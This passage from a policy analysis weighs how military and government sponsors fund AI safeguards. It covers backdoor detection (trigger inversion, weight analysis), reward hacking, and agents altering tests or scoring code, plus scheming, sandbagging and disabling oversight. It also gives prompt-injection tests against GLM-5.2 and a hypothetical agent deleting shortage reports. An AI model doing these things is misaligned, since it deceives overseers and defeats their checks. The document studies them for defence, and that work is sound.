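| GARD | DARPA | 2019 | Inputs that deceive a model | External |
| TrojAI | IARPA | 2019 | Backdoors hidden in a model | External |
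| ASIMOV | DARPA | 2024 | Autonomous systems that act unethically | Internal |
| SABER | DARPA | 2025 | Attacks on AI used in battle | External |
| AI Forge | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | 2026 | Opaque models, loss of control, attacks | Both |

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme has closed, according to Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*. Another DARPA programme, SABER, addresses similar concerns outside the laboratory. It is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, for AI in ground and air vehicles. Researchers had mostly tried attacks such as data poisoning in simulations or on controlled test sites. DARPA was preoccupied with enemy attacks, but in 2025 it still didn't know how well its AI would withstand them, and its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective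 Robustness (SABER)* describes the security risks of AI on a real battlefield as "largely unknown".

DARPA's ASIMOV programme concerns a system's own conduct. DARPA asked for proposals in January 2024, and ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems* reports that the agency chose seven organisations to work out how to measure the ethical difficulty of a military task and a machine's readiness for it. The intended users are Pentagon testers. The work is closer to testing whether a weapon would behave acceptably than whether a model has learned the wrong goal, but both problems can arise without an adversary.

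External programmes outnumber internal ones by only three to two, with one mixed. This count is weak evidence of priority, because one large programme can outspend several small ones. SABER's contract values are the easiest to trace. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA awarded $3.9 million to the arms company BAE Systems, and GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award of $4.7 million. The programme therefore costs at least $8.6 million.

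### What followed the AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for a research programme on interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control (keeping a system doing what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping a system working under deliberate attack). The plan put DARPA in charge, together with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre.

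The agencies announced the programme on 1 June 2026, a little over ten months later. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges, five for each subject. All five on robustness assume an attacker, while the other ten mostly concern failures that could happen without one. For instance, the challenge on steerability attributes many AI failures to goals that developers specified badly or that a model learned in training and misapplied in a new situation. The aim is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. For example, such an agent would ask about a blank stock field before ordering ten thousand fuel pumps.

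The challenge on sandboxes, the closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, requires researchers to assume that the agent itself may be untrustworthy. According to the challenge, "this lack of trust stems fundamentally from internal misalignment" or from unpredictable behaviour on long tasks. This approach applies a security method known as zero trust to the sponsor's own system, treating it as a potential intruder.

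DARPA's AI Forge is strong evidence that military sponsors can see internal dangers. Its challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's motive is still military, since it wants AI that commanders can trust in life-or-death situations. It thinks companies neglect the necessary research because the work has no immediate commercial payoff. A sponsor that fears an enemy may therefore fund internal safeguards because it can't use its weapons without them.

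One challenge, on continual learning, keeps the older focus on adversaries. In continual learning, a model keeps updating itself from new data while in use. The text states that the benefits outweigh the risks and calls for research on protecting the process from an adversary who feeds it bad data. A depot agent that kept learning from its own orders could drift without any adversary, since one mistaken order for pumps would make the next look normal. Part of the proposed research could help, because it tries to distinguish innocent changes in the data from hostile ones. But its purpose is to discard the hostile data, and innocent changes can also teach the agent the wrong thing.

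The funding is modest. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) describes several awards a year for projects of up to a year, costing $750,000 to $3 million or more each. In August 2026 the programme's website, which GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. It gave a first-round budget cap of $1.5 million per project. Each university could enter one proposal on one challenge per round, so how the money is split between internal and external dangers depends on which proposals the governing council picks. Even if ten of the fifteen challenges concern internal dangers, those dangers could receive more or less than two-thirds of the money.

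Ten projects at the cap would cost $15 million. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that at a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for military technology, described a rise in funding for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in fiscal 2027. Ten projects would cost less than 0.03% of that. The comparison is partly unfair because buying drones costs far more than studying models. It also doesn't show a preference for external safeguards, since the known SABER contracts are just as small beside $55 billion. The larger funding gap is between building autonomous systems and safeguarding them against any threat.

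### How a backdoor detector works

A backdoor, which the intelligence agencies also call a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a model and can switch on later. In an example from NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, an AI learns to read traffic signs from labelled pictures. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes ordinary tests, but anyone with a yellow sticker can make it misread one. The yellow square is called the trigger. A trigger can also be something that occurs naturally, as in IARPA's example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians and treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

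IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started work in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. The programme concentrated on finished models, because an agency that buys a model often can't see the data it was trained on. Research teams wrote trojan detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen and posted the scores publicly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods.

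Weight analysis is a way to detect backdoors by examining a model's weights without running it. Testers collect reference models, some clean and some with backdoors, and look for statistical differences between the two groups. Then they check which group a new model resembles. The method is quick and works well on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor are hard to pick out among the other weights.

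Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour. The tester picks a wrong answer, such as "speed limit", and has a computer search for the smallest change to the picture that produces it. A common version of the search minimises

L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|, where x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

averaged over many pictures x. Here p is a pattern, and m is a mask that determines which pixels the pattern replaces. The model's answer to the altered picture is f(x′), and L measures how far that answer is from the chosen wrong one, t. The last term penalises large masks, and λ sets how heavily. Most models will misread a stop sign if the pattern covers all of it. But if a patch of a few pixels turns nearly every stop sign into a speed limit, while every other wrong answer needs a large patch, the tester has probably found a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful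 approach, particularly as models grew, though it takes much more computing.

The results are mixed. A detector that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took significant work. NIST warns that a score on the public leaderboard measures a detector's performance only on the models in that test. Removing a backdoor without damaging the rest of the model remains an unsolved problem, so a cleaned model may still contain part of the backdoor. The programme could study large language models only after Meta released one in February 2023, and Reese and colleagues describe a "security crisis" in these models. There are too many possible texts to search for a trigger, which can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

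Anthropic told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it does not share its model weights. Without them, the Pentagon couldn't run weight analysis or most forms of trigger inversion on Claude.

### Would it find the deleted reports?

A depot agent that had learned to delete shortage reports would be hard to catch with either method. Trigger inversion looks for a small change to the input that switches bad behaviour on, but this agent deletes reports in the course of ordinary work, without needing a trigger. The tester also has to choose a wrong output for the search to target, and one who had never thought of deleted reports would not choose that output.

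Weight analysis depends on reference models that the testers know to be clean. If all the supplier's models were trained with the same reward, they may all have the same fault, and then none would stand out.

TrojAI did, however, unintentionally produce some work that applies to failures without an attacker. The teams found that models can develop weaknesses much like backdoors on their own. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly in pictures with grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise them. An enemy could exploit this shortcut, but it could also cause the model to misidentify a cow on a beach without any attack. Reese and colleagues report that some of their methods can help find and fix AI safety flaws of this kind. This is evidence that research on defending against enemies can reduce internal failures, although a mistaken association about cows is simpler than an objective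 that an agent pursues over many steps.

### Compromise and misalignment

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares models compromised by an enemy with misaligned models. The two may behave much alike, and many of the same tools can detect or contain both. But misalignment can come from training alone, and it may get worse as models become more capable.

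The paper gives the example of an agent that learned to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right anyway. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and nothing in its training had distinguished the two. This agent does have something like a trigger, since its fault appears only when the coin is moved. A tester who varied the coin's position would have found the fault quickly, but would have had to think of doing so. Methods that search for conditions of failure may therefore carry over to faults like this better than methods that search for a planted patch.

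CNAS also cites an experiment in which Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that safety training did not remove them. This is better evidence about compromise than about misalignment, because the researchers planted the fault on purpose. A later experiment bears more directly on misalignment. Models that had learned to cheat for reward in training went on to misbehave in unrelated tasks. Standard safety training made them appear aligned on prompts like those used in the safety training, but they stayed misaligned elsewhere.

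The weaker half of the comparison is the claim that misalignment gets worse as systems become more capable. According to CNAS, engineering improvements make an error-prone targeting system more accurate, but they make one that has learned the wrong targets better at finding those targets. That seems right, but a system with a backdoor can also do more damage as it becomes more capable, so the difference has to lie in how often the fault arises. CNAS argues that developers now rely heavily on rewarding models for completing tasks, which also rewards any shortcut that earns a high score. Its own evidence is mixed. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were more capable than earlier models and cheated more, but the companies' next models were more capable still and misbehaved less. Misalignment doesn't have to grow with capability if developers work on it, and CNAS acknowledges this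 when it calls their progress "fitful".

A fault that training left hidden in an AI system might first appear in war, because a battlefield is full of situations missing from the training data and an enemy will try to create more of them. CNAS therefore wants DARPA, IARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund alignment research, which competing companies have reason to neglect, and wants CAISI to add alignment to its evaluations. Britain already funds such research through its own AI institute.

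### Filters, access limits and logs

Most safeguards that a ministry buys against intruders are more ordinary than backdoor detectors. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters on a running model and continuous monitoring. How much these would help with the depot agent's own failures depends on what each one responds to.

An input filter screens for hostile content, so it would miss a blank stock field. Adding a rule that rejects incomplete records would be easy, but only for someone who already knew about the problem. A filter also does nothing about a goal that the agent learned before the filter was installed. Input filters therefore probably carry over poorly to these problems.

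Access limits restrict what the agent does, whatever the reason. If it can order no more than a hundred pumps without a signature, neither a hijacker nor a blank field can cause an unsigned order for ten thousand. Of the three safeguards, access limits carry over best from one threat to another, although they won't protect the shortage reports if editing reports is part of the agent's job. They may also weaken over time. As CNAS points out, wider access is worth more when a system is more capable, so the pressure to relax the limits grows with capability.

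After an attack or an accident, logs help people find out what went wrong and stop it from happening again, though they prevent nothing directly. One of the AI Forge challenges is about failures that appear only after a long series of steps, where the cause may be a small event much earlier or a gradual drift. Nobody could trace such failures without a complete record. But the logs would show the deleted reports under the agent's own name, so a security team looking for intruders could overlook them. The carry-over is probably moderate at best unless someone else reads the logs too.

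A sponsor could replace these judgements with measurements. CNAS recommends control evaluations, in which a red team gets the access that a misaligned model would have and looks for ways to do harm. The share of attempts that existing security measures catch would be a rough estimate of carry-over. In the earlier invented example with a budget of four, the harm caused by a biased budget rose from about 2 units to 13 when carry-over fell from a half to a quarter.

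### A proposal for the Pentagon's tests

In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (October 2025), Pistillo and Stix worked out how tests for scheming could fit into the Pentagon's existing procedures. Both work at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, meaning pursuing a misaligned goal while hiding it. The Pentagon's AI principles already require systems to be reliable, meaning that they dependably do their job and avoid undesirable behaviour, and governable, meaning that people can switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Pistillo and Stix argue that a scheming model is neither, so the department could test for scheming without adopting a new threat model.

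The tests would begin in a controlled setting while the system is still in development. Testers would look for at least eight kinds of behaviour, including sabotage, deliberate underperformance and attempts to disable oversight. They would repeat the tests in realistic conditions, first with little at stake and no classified information, then with higher stakes and classified information. If the model behaved in a worrying way, it would return to the earlier stage. Officials would also write down in advance what results they expect, so that they could not lower the standard unnoticed to meet a deadline.

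Pistillo and Stix compare testing a model for scheming to a background check. It can turn up reasons to distrust a model, but they know of no test that could prove one reliable. An organisation that runs scheming tests has an interest in recommending them, but so does anyone else with the expertise.

Their most practical suggestion is about contracts. They describe all four of the Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI companies as "other transaction" agreements, so the department could make good test results a condition for moving from a prototype to a full production contract. That would give the supplier of the depot agent a financial reason to work on the deleted reports, and so correct the incentive problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. This approach would also require testers.

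### Half the office

In May 2025, the Pentagon cut back its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said the office had been cut by half and saw this as a sign that the department wanted AI faster and without the rigorous checks it had developed since the 1980s. The office wrote the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI, which requires the government to test with data that the contractor didn't use for training.

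When the Pentagon made its deals with the four AI companies that July, DefenseScoop asked how it had vetted their models. An official replied that the department was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and declined to add anything. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should simply have promised to work with the companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, which would let the government examine the models much more closely.

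In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". An operational risk is normally something that testers look for, such as an agent that misreads blank fields, but here the term refers to the delay that testing causes.

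Hegseth also redefined responsible AI at the department as truthful AI that people use securely and lawfully. That definition keeps security but omits reliability and the ability to switch a system off, both of which were part of the older principles. This fits the hypothesis better than most of the evidence on testing does. Five months later, however, the White House memorandum on national security AI required reliable and controllable systems.

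The cut itself is harder to attribute to fear of enemies, because operational testers also examine how a system holds up under attack. SABER is developing its red-team methods for that kind of test. Hegseth's list of barriers also included security approvals, so haste is the simpler explanation, as it was for the January strategy.

The case for change is that the old system was slow and duplicated work. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper by a Navy lieutenant, provides some of the evidence. Approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer, far beyond the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. The Army may have to assess the same system separately for its office network and for units in the field. If the Air Force has certified an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants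 to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers start again and are not required to read the Air Force's results.

The delays and duplication are real problems, and delay can hurt people waiting for a useful tool, but they are a poor argument for halving the central test office. The months of waiting are mostly for security approval, which is separate from operational testing. The duplication arises because the armed services set their own standards of evidence, and a central office is well placed to give them a common one. Courtney wants shared standards, a certification route that varies with risk, and more security testing during operational trials. Courtney is less enthusiastic about the new board that can waive requirements, because it deals with delays one at a time after they arise.

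The assessment team that Congress created in section 1533 of the defence act could write some of those common standards, but some tests would still have to be repeated. Courtney accepts that different uses need different evidence, and points out that the services label and store their data differently. A Navy test might show that the depot agent handles blank fields correctly, but the agent could still order the pumps if the Army's stock system records a missing number as zero.

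## Government AI institutes in Britain, the United States and China

National AI institutes could supply the shared tests that military buyers lack. They don't have to equip ships or depots, so they should be under less of the time pressure that makes the Pentagon's record hard to interpret. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If attention to hostile actors crowds out work on a model's own failures, both should have done less of that work after the name changes. Britain's institute kept most of it. The US centre has published little, although guidance it helped to write in October 2026 deals specifically with such failures.

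### Britain kept most of its research

The British government launched its institute in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit. Its stated goal, which eWeek quotes, was to "explore all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name in Munich on 14 February 2025. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

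Kyle said that the renamed institute's work "won't change", and his written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), gives some reason to believe him. After a long passage on criminals and weapons, it cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks may also come "from the models themselves". Kyle wrote that the full extent of these risks is unknown, but that Britain "cannot afford to ignore them".

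The seven examples the AI Security Institute gives of its current research areas are consistent with that. Cyber misuse and safeguards concern people who would use AI to do harm. Alignment, control and autonomy concern the systems themselves: how reliably they behave as intended, how to oversee them if they are somewhat misaligned, and whether they can copy themselves or evade control. Human influence and societal resilience could involve either kind of danger. Someone on the control team would have a professional reason to look for a depot agent that deletes shortage reports.

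In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems to their intended behaviour. It started with more than £15 million, some of it from companies and other governments. The project funds research towards an internal safeguard, even though the institute's new name refers to security.

The renaming had a drawback for Britain. Kyle's statement excludes bias and discrimination from the institute's core work, and bias can arise without an attacker. If the depot agent learned from old orders that remote bases get their parts late, it might go on serving them last. The statement leaves such problems to other programmes in Kyle's department, including one on fairness and another on AI assurance, but those programmes do not have the institute's access to unreleased models.

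After the British institute announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear AI for military use before it was ready. Khlaaf wanted safety evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. The British institute does depend on companies for early access to their models and describes its role as supporting their safety decisions, so a good alignment team there can find a fault without being able to stop anyone from deploying the model.

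### The US centre's three names

The US institute was smaller from the start. EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute* lists an initial budget of $10 million and testing agreements signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute had no power to regulate. Its early output included a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run jointly with Britain, and draft guidelines on preventing misuse, so guarding against hostile users was already a large part of its work.

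Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first new name on 3 June 2025. According to MeriTalk, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Calling national security a pretext for the old restrictions is odd for a sponsor preoccupied with enemies, although Lutnick also promised that commercial AI would remain secure.

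The centre's mandate gives more weight to foreign threats. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current version, under which the centre is industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. The centre evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

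This list does not require the centre to check whether an American model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. The examples all concern what somebody might do with a model or to it. The duty to improve the security of AI systems could be read to cover unintended goals too, and so could the word "demonstrable", since researchers have demonstrated misaligned behaviour many times.

The longer name dates from autumn 2026. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says that on 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) throughout the executive branch. NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), since updated, identifies the order as Executive Order 14434. NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page used the new term by 30 September, and the centre was using its new name by mid-October.

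This second renaming applied to every agency and left the centre's mandate almost unchanged, so it is not evidence of a new threat model. Under the June 2025 text, which Texas Border Business reprinted, the centre was to work with a particular NIST laboratory to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". The current text replaces the laboratory with NIST staff and "AI" with "SI".

| | Britain before | Britain after | US before | US after |
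|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | All risks, from bias to loss of control | Risks with security implications, including some from the models themselves | Safe, secure and transparent development | Demonstrable national security risks, and comparison with foreign systems |
| Money | £100 million to start the taskforce it grew out of | £66 million a year | $10 million initially | $10 million a year |
| Examples of work | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cyber misuse, alignment, control, autonomy | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, misuse guidelines | Assessments of Chinese models, incident guidance |

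### What the US centre tests

The public record of the US centre's testing is thin and lopsided. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. An Associated Press story from November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), goes further and reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research.

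NIST lists several releases from after June, including assessments of models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI, but it seems to have stopped publishing about American models. Every model assessment on its list since the 2025 renaming is of a Chinese model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what such a test covers. The centre measured the model's general ability in mathematics, science and software, and found it similar to that of a leading American model released about six months earlier. It measured hacking ability separately. It also tried to hijack the model by planting instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. Publicly known attacks never succeeded, but an automated system tailored other attacks to the model, and some of these succeeded. The centre also tested which malicious requests the model would refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly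 malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working exploits, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

If the depot agent ran on GLM-5.2, the ministry would learn a good deal from the assessment about how the agent might respond to the hidden instruction in the supplier's invoice. It would learn nothing about whether the agent might delete shortage reports, because the assessment has no section on sabotage, deception or resistance to being switched off. The capability scores are a little relevant to ordinary mistakes, but solving competition mathematics problems is very different from handling blank stock fields.

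Lack of access does not explain the gap. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, which gave it better access than outside testers usually get to a closed American model. It could have given the model a long office task with a tempting shortcut and watched what the model did.

Other published assessments are similar. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises one that mainly compares capabilities. The centre's evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, does include a "CCP alignment score" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party), which NIST also reports for OpenAI's GPT-5. The score concerns political content and has little to do with misalignment, since a model that repeats the party's positions may be doing what its developer wanted.

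The centre has published one study of models misbehaving with no attacker involved, a December 2025 account of how AI agents cheat in its own tests. NIST says the centre built a tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating. It also says that agents with access to code or the internet have many unintended ways to solve a task, and that other evaluators had caught models altering the tests or the scoring code.

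This closely resembles the depot agent's behaviour, since rewriting the scoring code and deleting shortage reports both improve an agent's results by tampering with the evidence. The centre was interested mainly because cheating invalidates test scores, so it treated the behaviour as a measurement problem, but the tool would still find it. An evaluator with a national security remit ended up building a tool that is useful against internal failures, because its own work depended on it.

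The published assessments are also only a small share of the centre's evaluations. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives, and that developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such models helps show the most they could do for an attacker, but is less informative about how they will behave for ordinary customers. The centre may have tested for misalignment in the unpublished evaluations, but outsiders cannot check.

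They are unlikely to be able to check soon. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents on the government's voluntary testing scheme, despite reaching an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### A definition with no enemy in it

In October 2026 the centre issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, a step its mandate would not lead one to expect. It did so with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is about the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise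 either the limits its operator has set on its task or the means of human oversight.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. A footnote excludes incidents caused primarily by prompt injection or deliberate backdoors, because in those cases somebody instructed the agent. The three agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate in the AI system, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target an information system.

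So an intelligence agency and two security bodies used the vocabulary of cyber defence to define a danger that involves no attacker. No other official US text described so far isolates internal failure as clearly. The definition would cover the deleted shortage reports, provided that deleting them hid the shortages from the agent's overseers. It probably wouldn't cover the ten thousand fuel pumps, which were a mistake within the agent's permitted task. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is broader, since the report it announces covers attacks, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

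The timing fits the prediction that internal safeguards come after something has gone wrong. ABC News describes alarming reports in the preceding months of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and in September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". But NIST held its workshop in May, in response to the AI Action Plan, so officials had begun work on malfunctions before September.

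The guidance is still not binding, and a company that ignores it loses no contract. The centre's next publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), returned to the familiar subject of uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. It is a draft guide to measuring uplift and is open for comment until February 2027. Testers commonly use uplift to judge whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon.

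### China's official warnings

China's official texts on AI refer to the loss of human control more openly than the US centre's mandate does. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use, and wider effects on society. The new version added a principle on preventing loss of control, so in China, as in the United States, a cybersecurity body has documented a danger from the AI system itself.

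In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

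These texts do not show what China spends. The framework is guidance, the planning agency's standards are still to come, and the essay is a journal argument. An essay on global governance may also have a diplomatic purpose, since a country that is somewhat behind has reason to recommend restraint to the leader. The warnings could still be sincere. But a Chinese depot agent would be safer only if somebody paid for the tests, and a budget line like Britain's £66 million, or even the US centre's $10 million, would be better evidence of that funding than any of the three documents.

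China's case shows that ranking countries by official language alone can mislead. By that measure, China might rank ahead of the United States on internal safeguards. Britain, judged only by Kyle's list of criminals and weapons, would rank much lower than its research deserves.

### Why Britain and the US diverged

The threat model explains less than the institutes' new names suggest. After 2025, the British and American governments both asked their institutes to make cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons high priorities. The institutes also ran some of these tests together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one joint test from July 2026, and UK AISI separately tested the ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to attack simulated networks. Although the two institutes have much the same top threat, UK AISI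 has a large public programme on alignment and CAISI has very little.

The evidence still fits a narrower version of the hypothesis. Perhaps the threat a sponsor puts first matters less than whether it lists the models themselves as a danger at all. Kyle's statement listed them, though below other dangers, and the US mandate did not. But the influence could have run the other way, because the institute's researchers may have persuaded ministers to include the passage.

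The staff of Britain's AI Security Institute are a plausible reason it has kept working on alignment. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and its chief technology officer came from OpenAI's governance team. People with these backgrounds would probably keep working on alignment whatever the institute was called, as long as it let them. The work has apparently continued under an interim director who came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

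But the US institute also began with a well-known alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, as its head of AI safety, so founding staff cannot be the whole explanation. Continuity may matter more. The US centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, and ABC News cites two former officials who say that the centre's staff have been asked to report informally to the White House. A long research programme would struggle under those conditions, whatever its mandate. Politics may in turn have caused the instability, and researchers who care about alignment may stay in Britain because Britain funds that work.

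Money clearly limits what the US centre can do. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to an Associated Press comparison. If Britain spent an eighth of its £66 million on alignment and control, that alone would roughly match the US centre's entire budget. But the US figure was also about $10 million before the centre was renamed, so budget cannot explain a change of emphasis in 2025. A small budget also doesn't determine what the centre studies, and it chose to spend some of its money on repeated assessments of Chinese models.

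Congress has encouraged that choice to some extent. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the centre had no permanent leader and that its assessment of Chinese models' safety had gaps. He made both complaints in a press release that Targeted News Service carried.

Politics best explains the American change. The centre got its new mandate under a new administration whose officials objected to regulation, while China was the main rival both before and after. The Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, which is as much an economic aim as a military one. A department that wants to sell American technology has a reason not to publish unflattering tests of it, which would explain the public focus on Chinese models even without any fear of attack.

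Politics is a weaker explanation for Britain. eWeek connects the British renaming with the Labour government's friendlier approach to business and notes its closeness to US policy at the time. If that is right, politics led to the new name and the removal of bias from the remit, but alignment remained, perhaps because it had never become a partisan subject in Britain.

Another, simpler possibility is that the Americans put the work somewhere else. DARPA's AI Forge programme, for example, covers misalignment and control. Comparing only the US centre and Britain's institute would miss that research, as well as the British government's work on bias, which is done outside the institute.

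These three cases are not enough to decide among the explanations. Britain and the United States differ in staff, budget, politics and the wording of the mandate, and China differs from both in almost everything, including how much outsiders can see. The renamings also came four months apart, when many governments were losing interest in the word "safety", so they are hardly independent.

Changing one factor at a time would be more informative, and Congress might do that. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the US centre into law and authorise funding for it. If the centre's budget rose several times over under the same mandate and it began to publish tests of models' own misbehaviour, lack of money would look like the main obstacle.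 If it produced more assessments of Chinese models instead, the mandate and the politics behind it would be more likely obstacles.

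## Military accidents and the safeguards that followed

Armed forces have run dangerous automated machines for decades, and their accidents provide a longer record than the AI institutes do. This record is most relevant to the prediction that sponsors focused on enemies fund internal safeguards only after something has gone wrong. Few of these machines used AI in the modern sense, but their sponsors faced the same choice about which dangers to fund safeguards against.

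### A clock that ran for a hundred hours

The US Army designed its Patriot air defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe. It expected each battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead put batteries at fixed sites in Saudi Arabia and Israel to stop Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about 3,750 miles an hour. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

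GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the system's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds when it needed to predict where a missile would be. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals, so the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 per tick. The battery had been running for 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

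3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles an hour covers about 575 metres in that time, so the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. (GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies a somewhat faster missile.) GAO estimated that a battery would lose its target after about 20 hours of continuous running.

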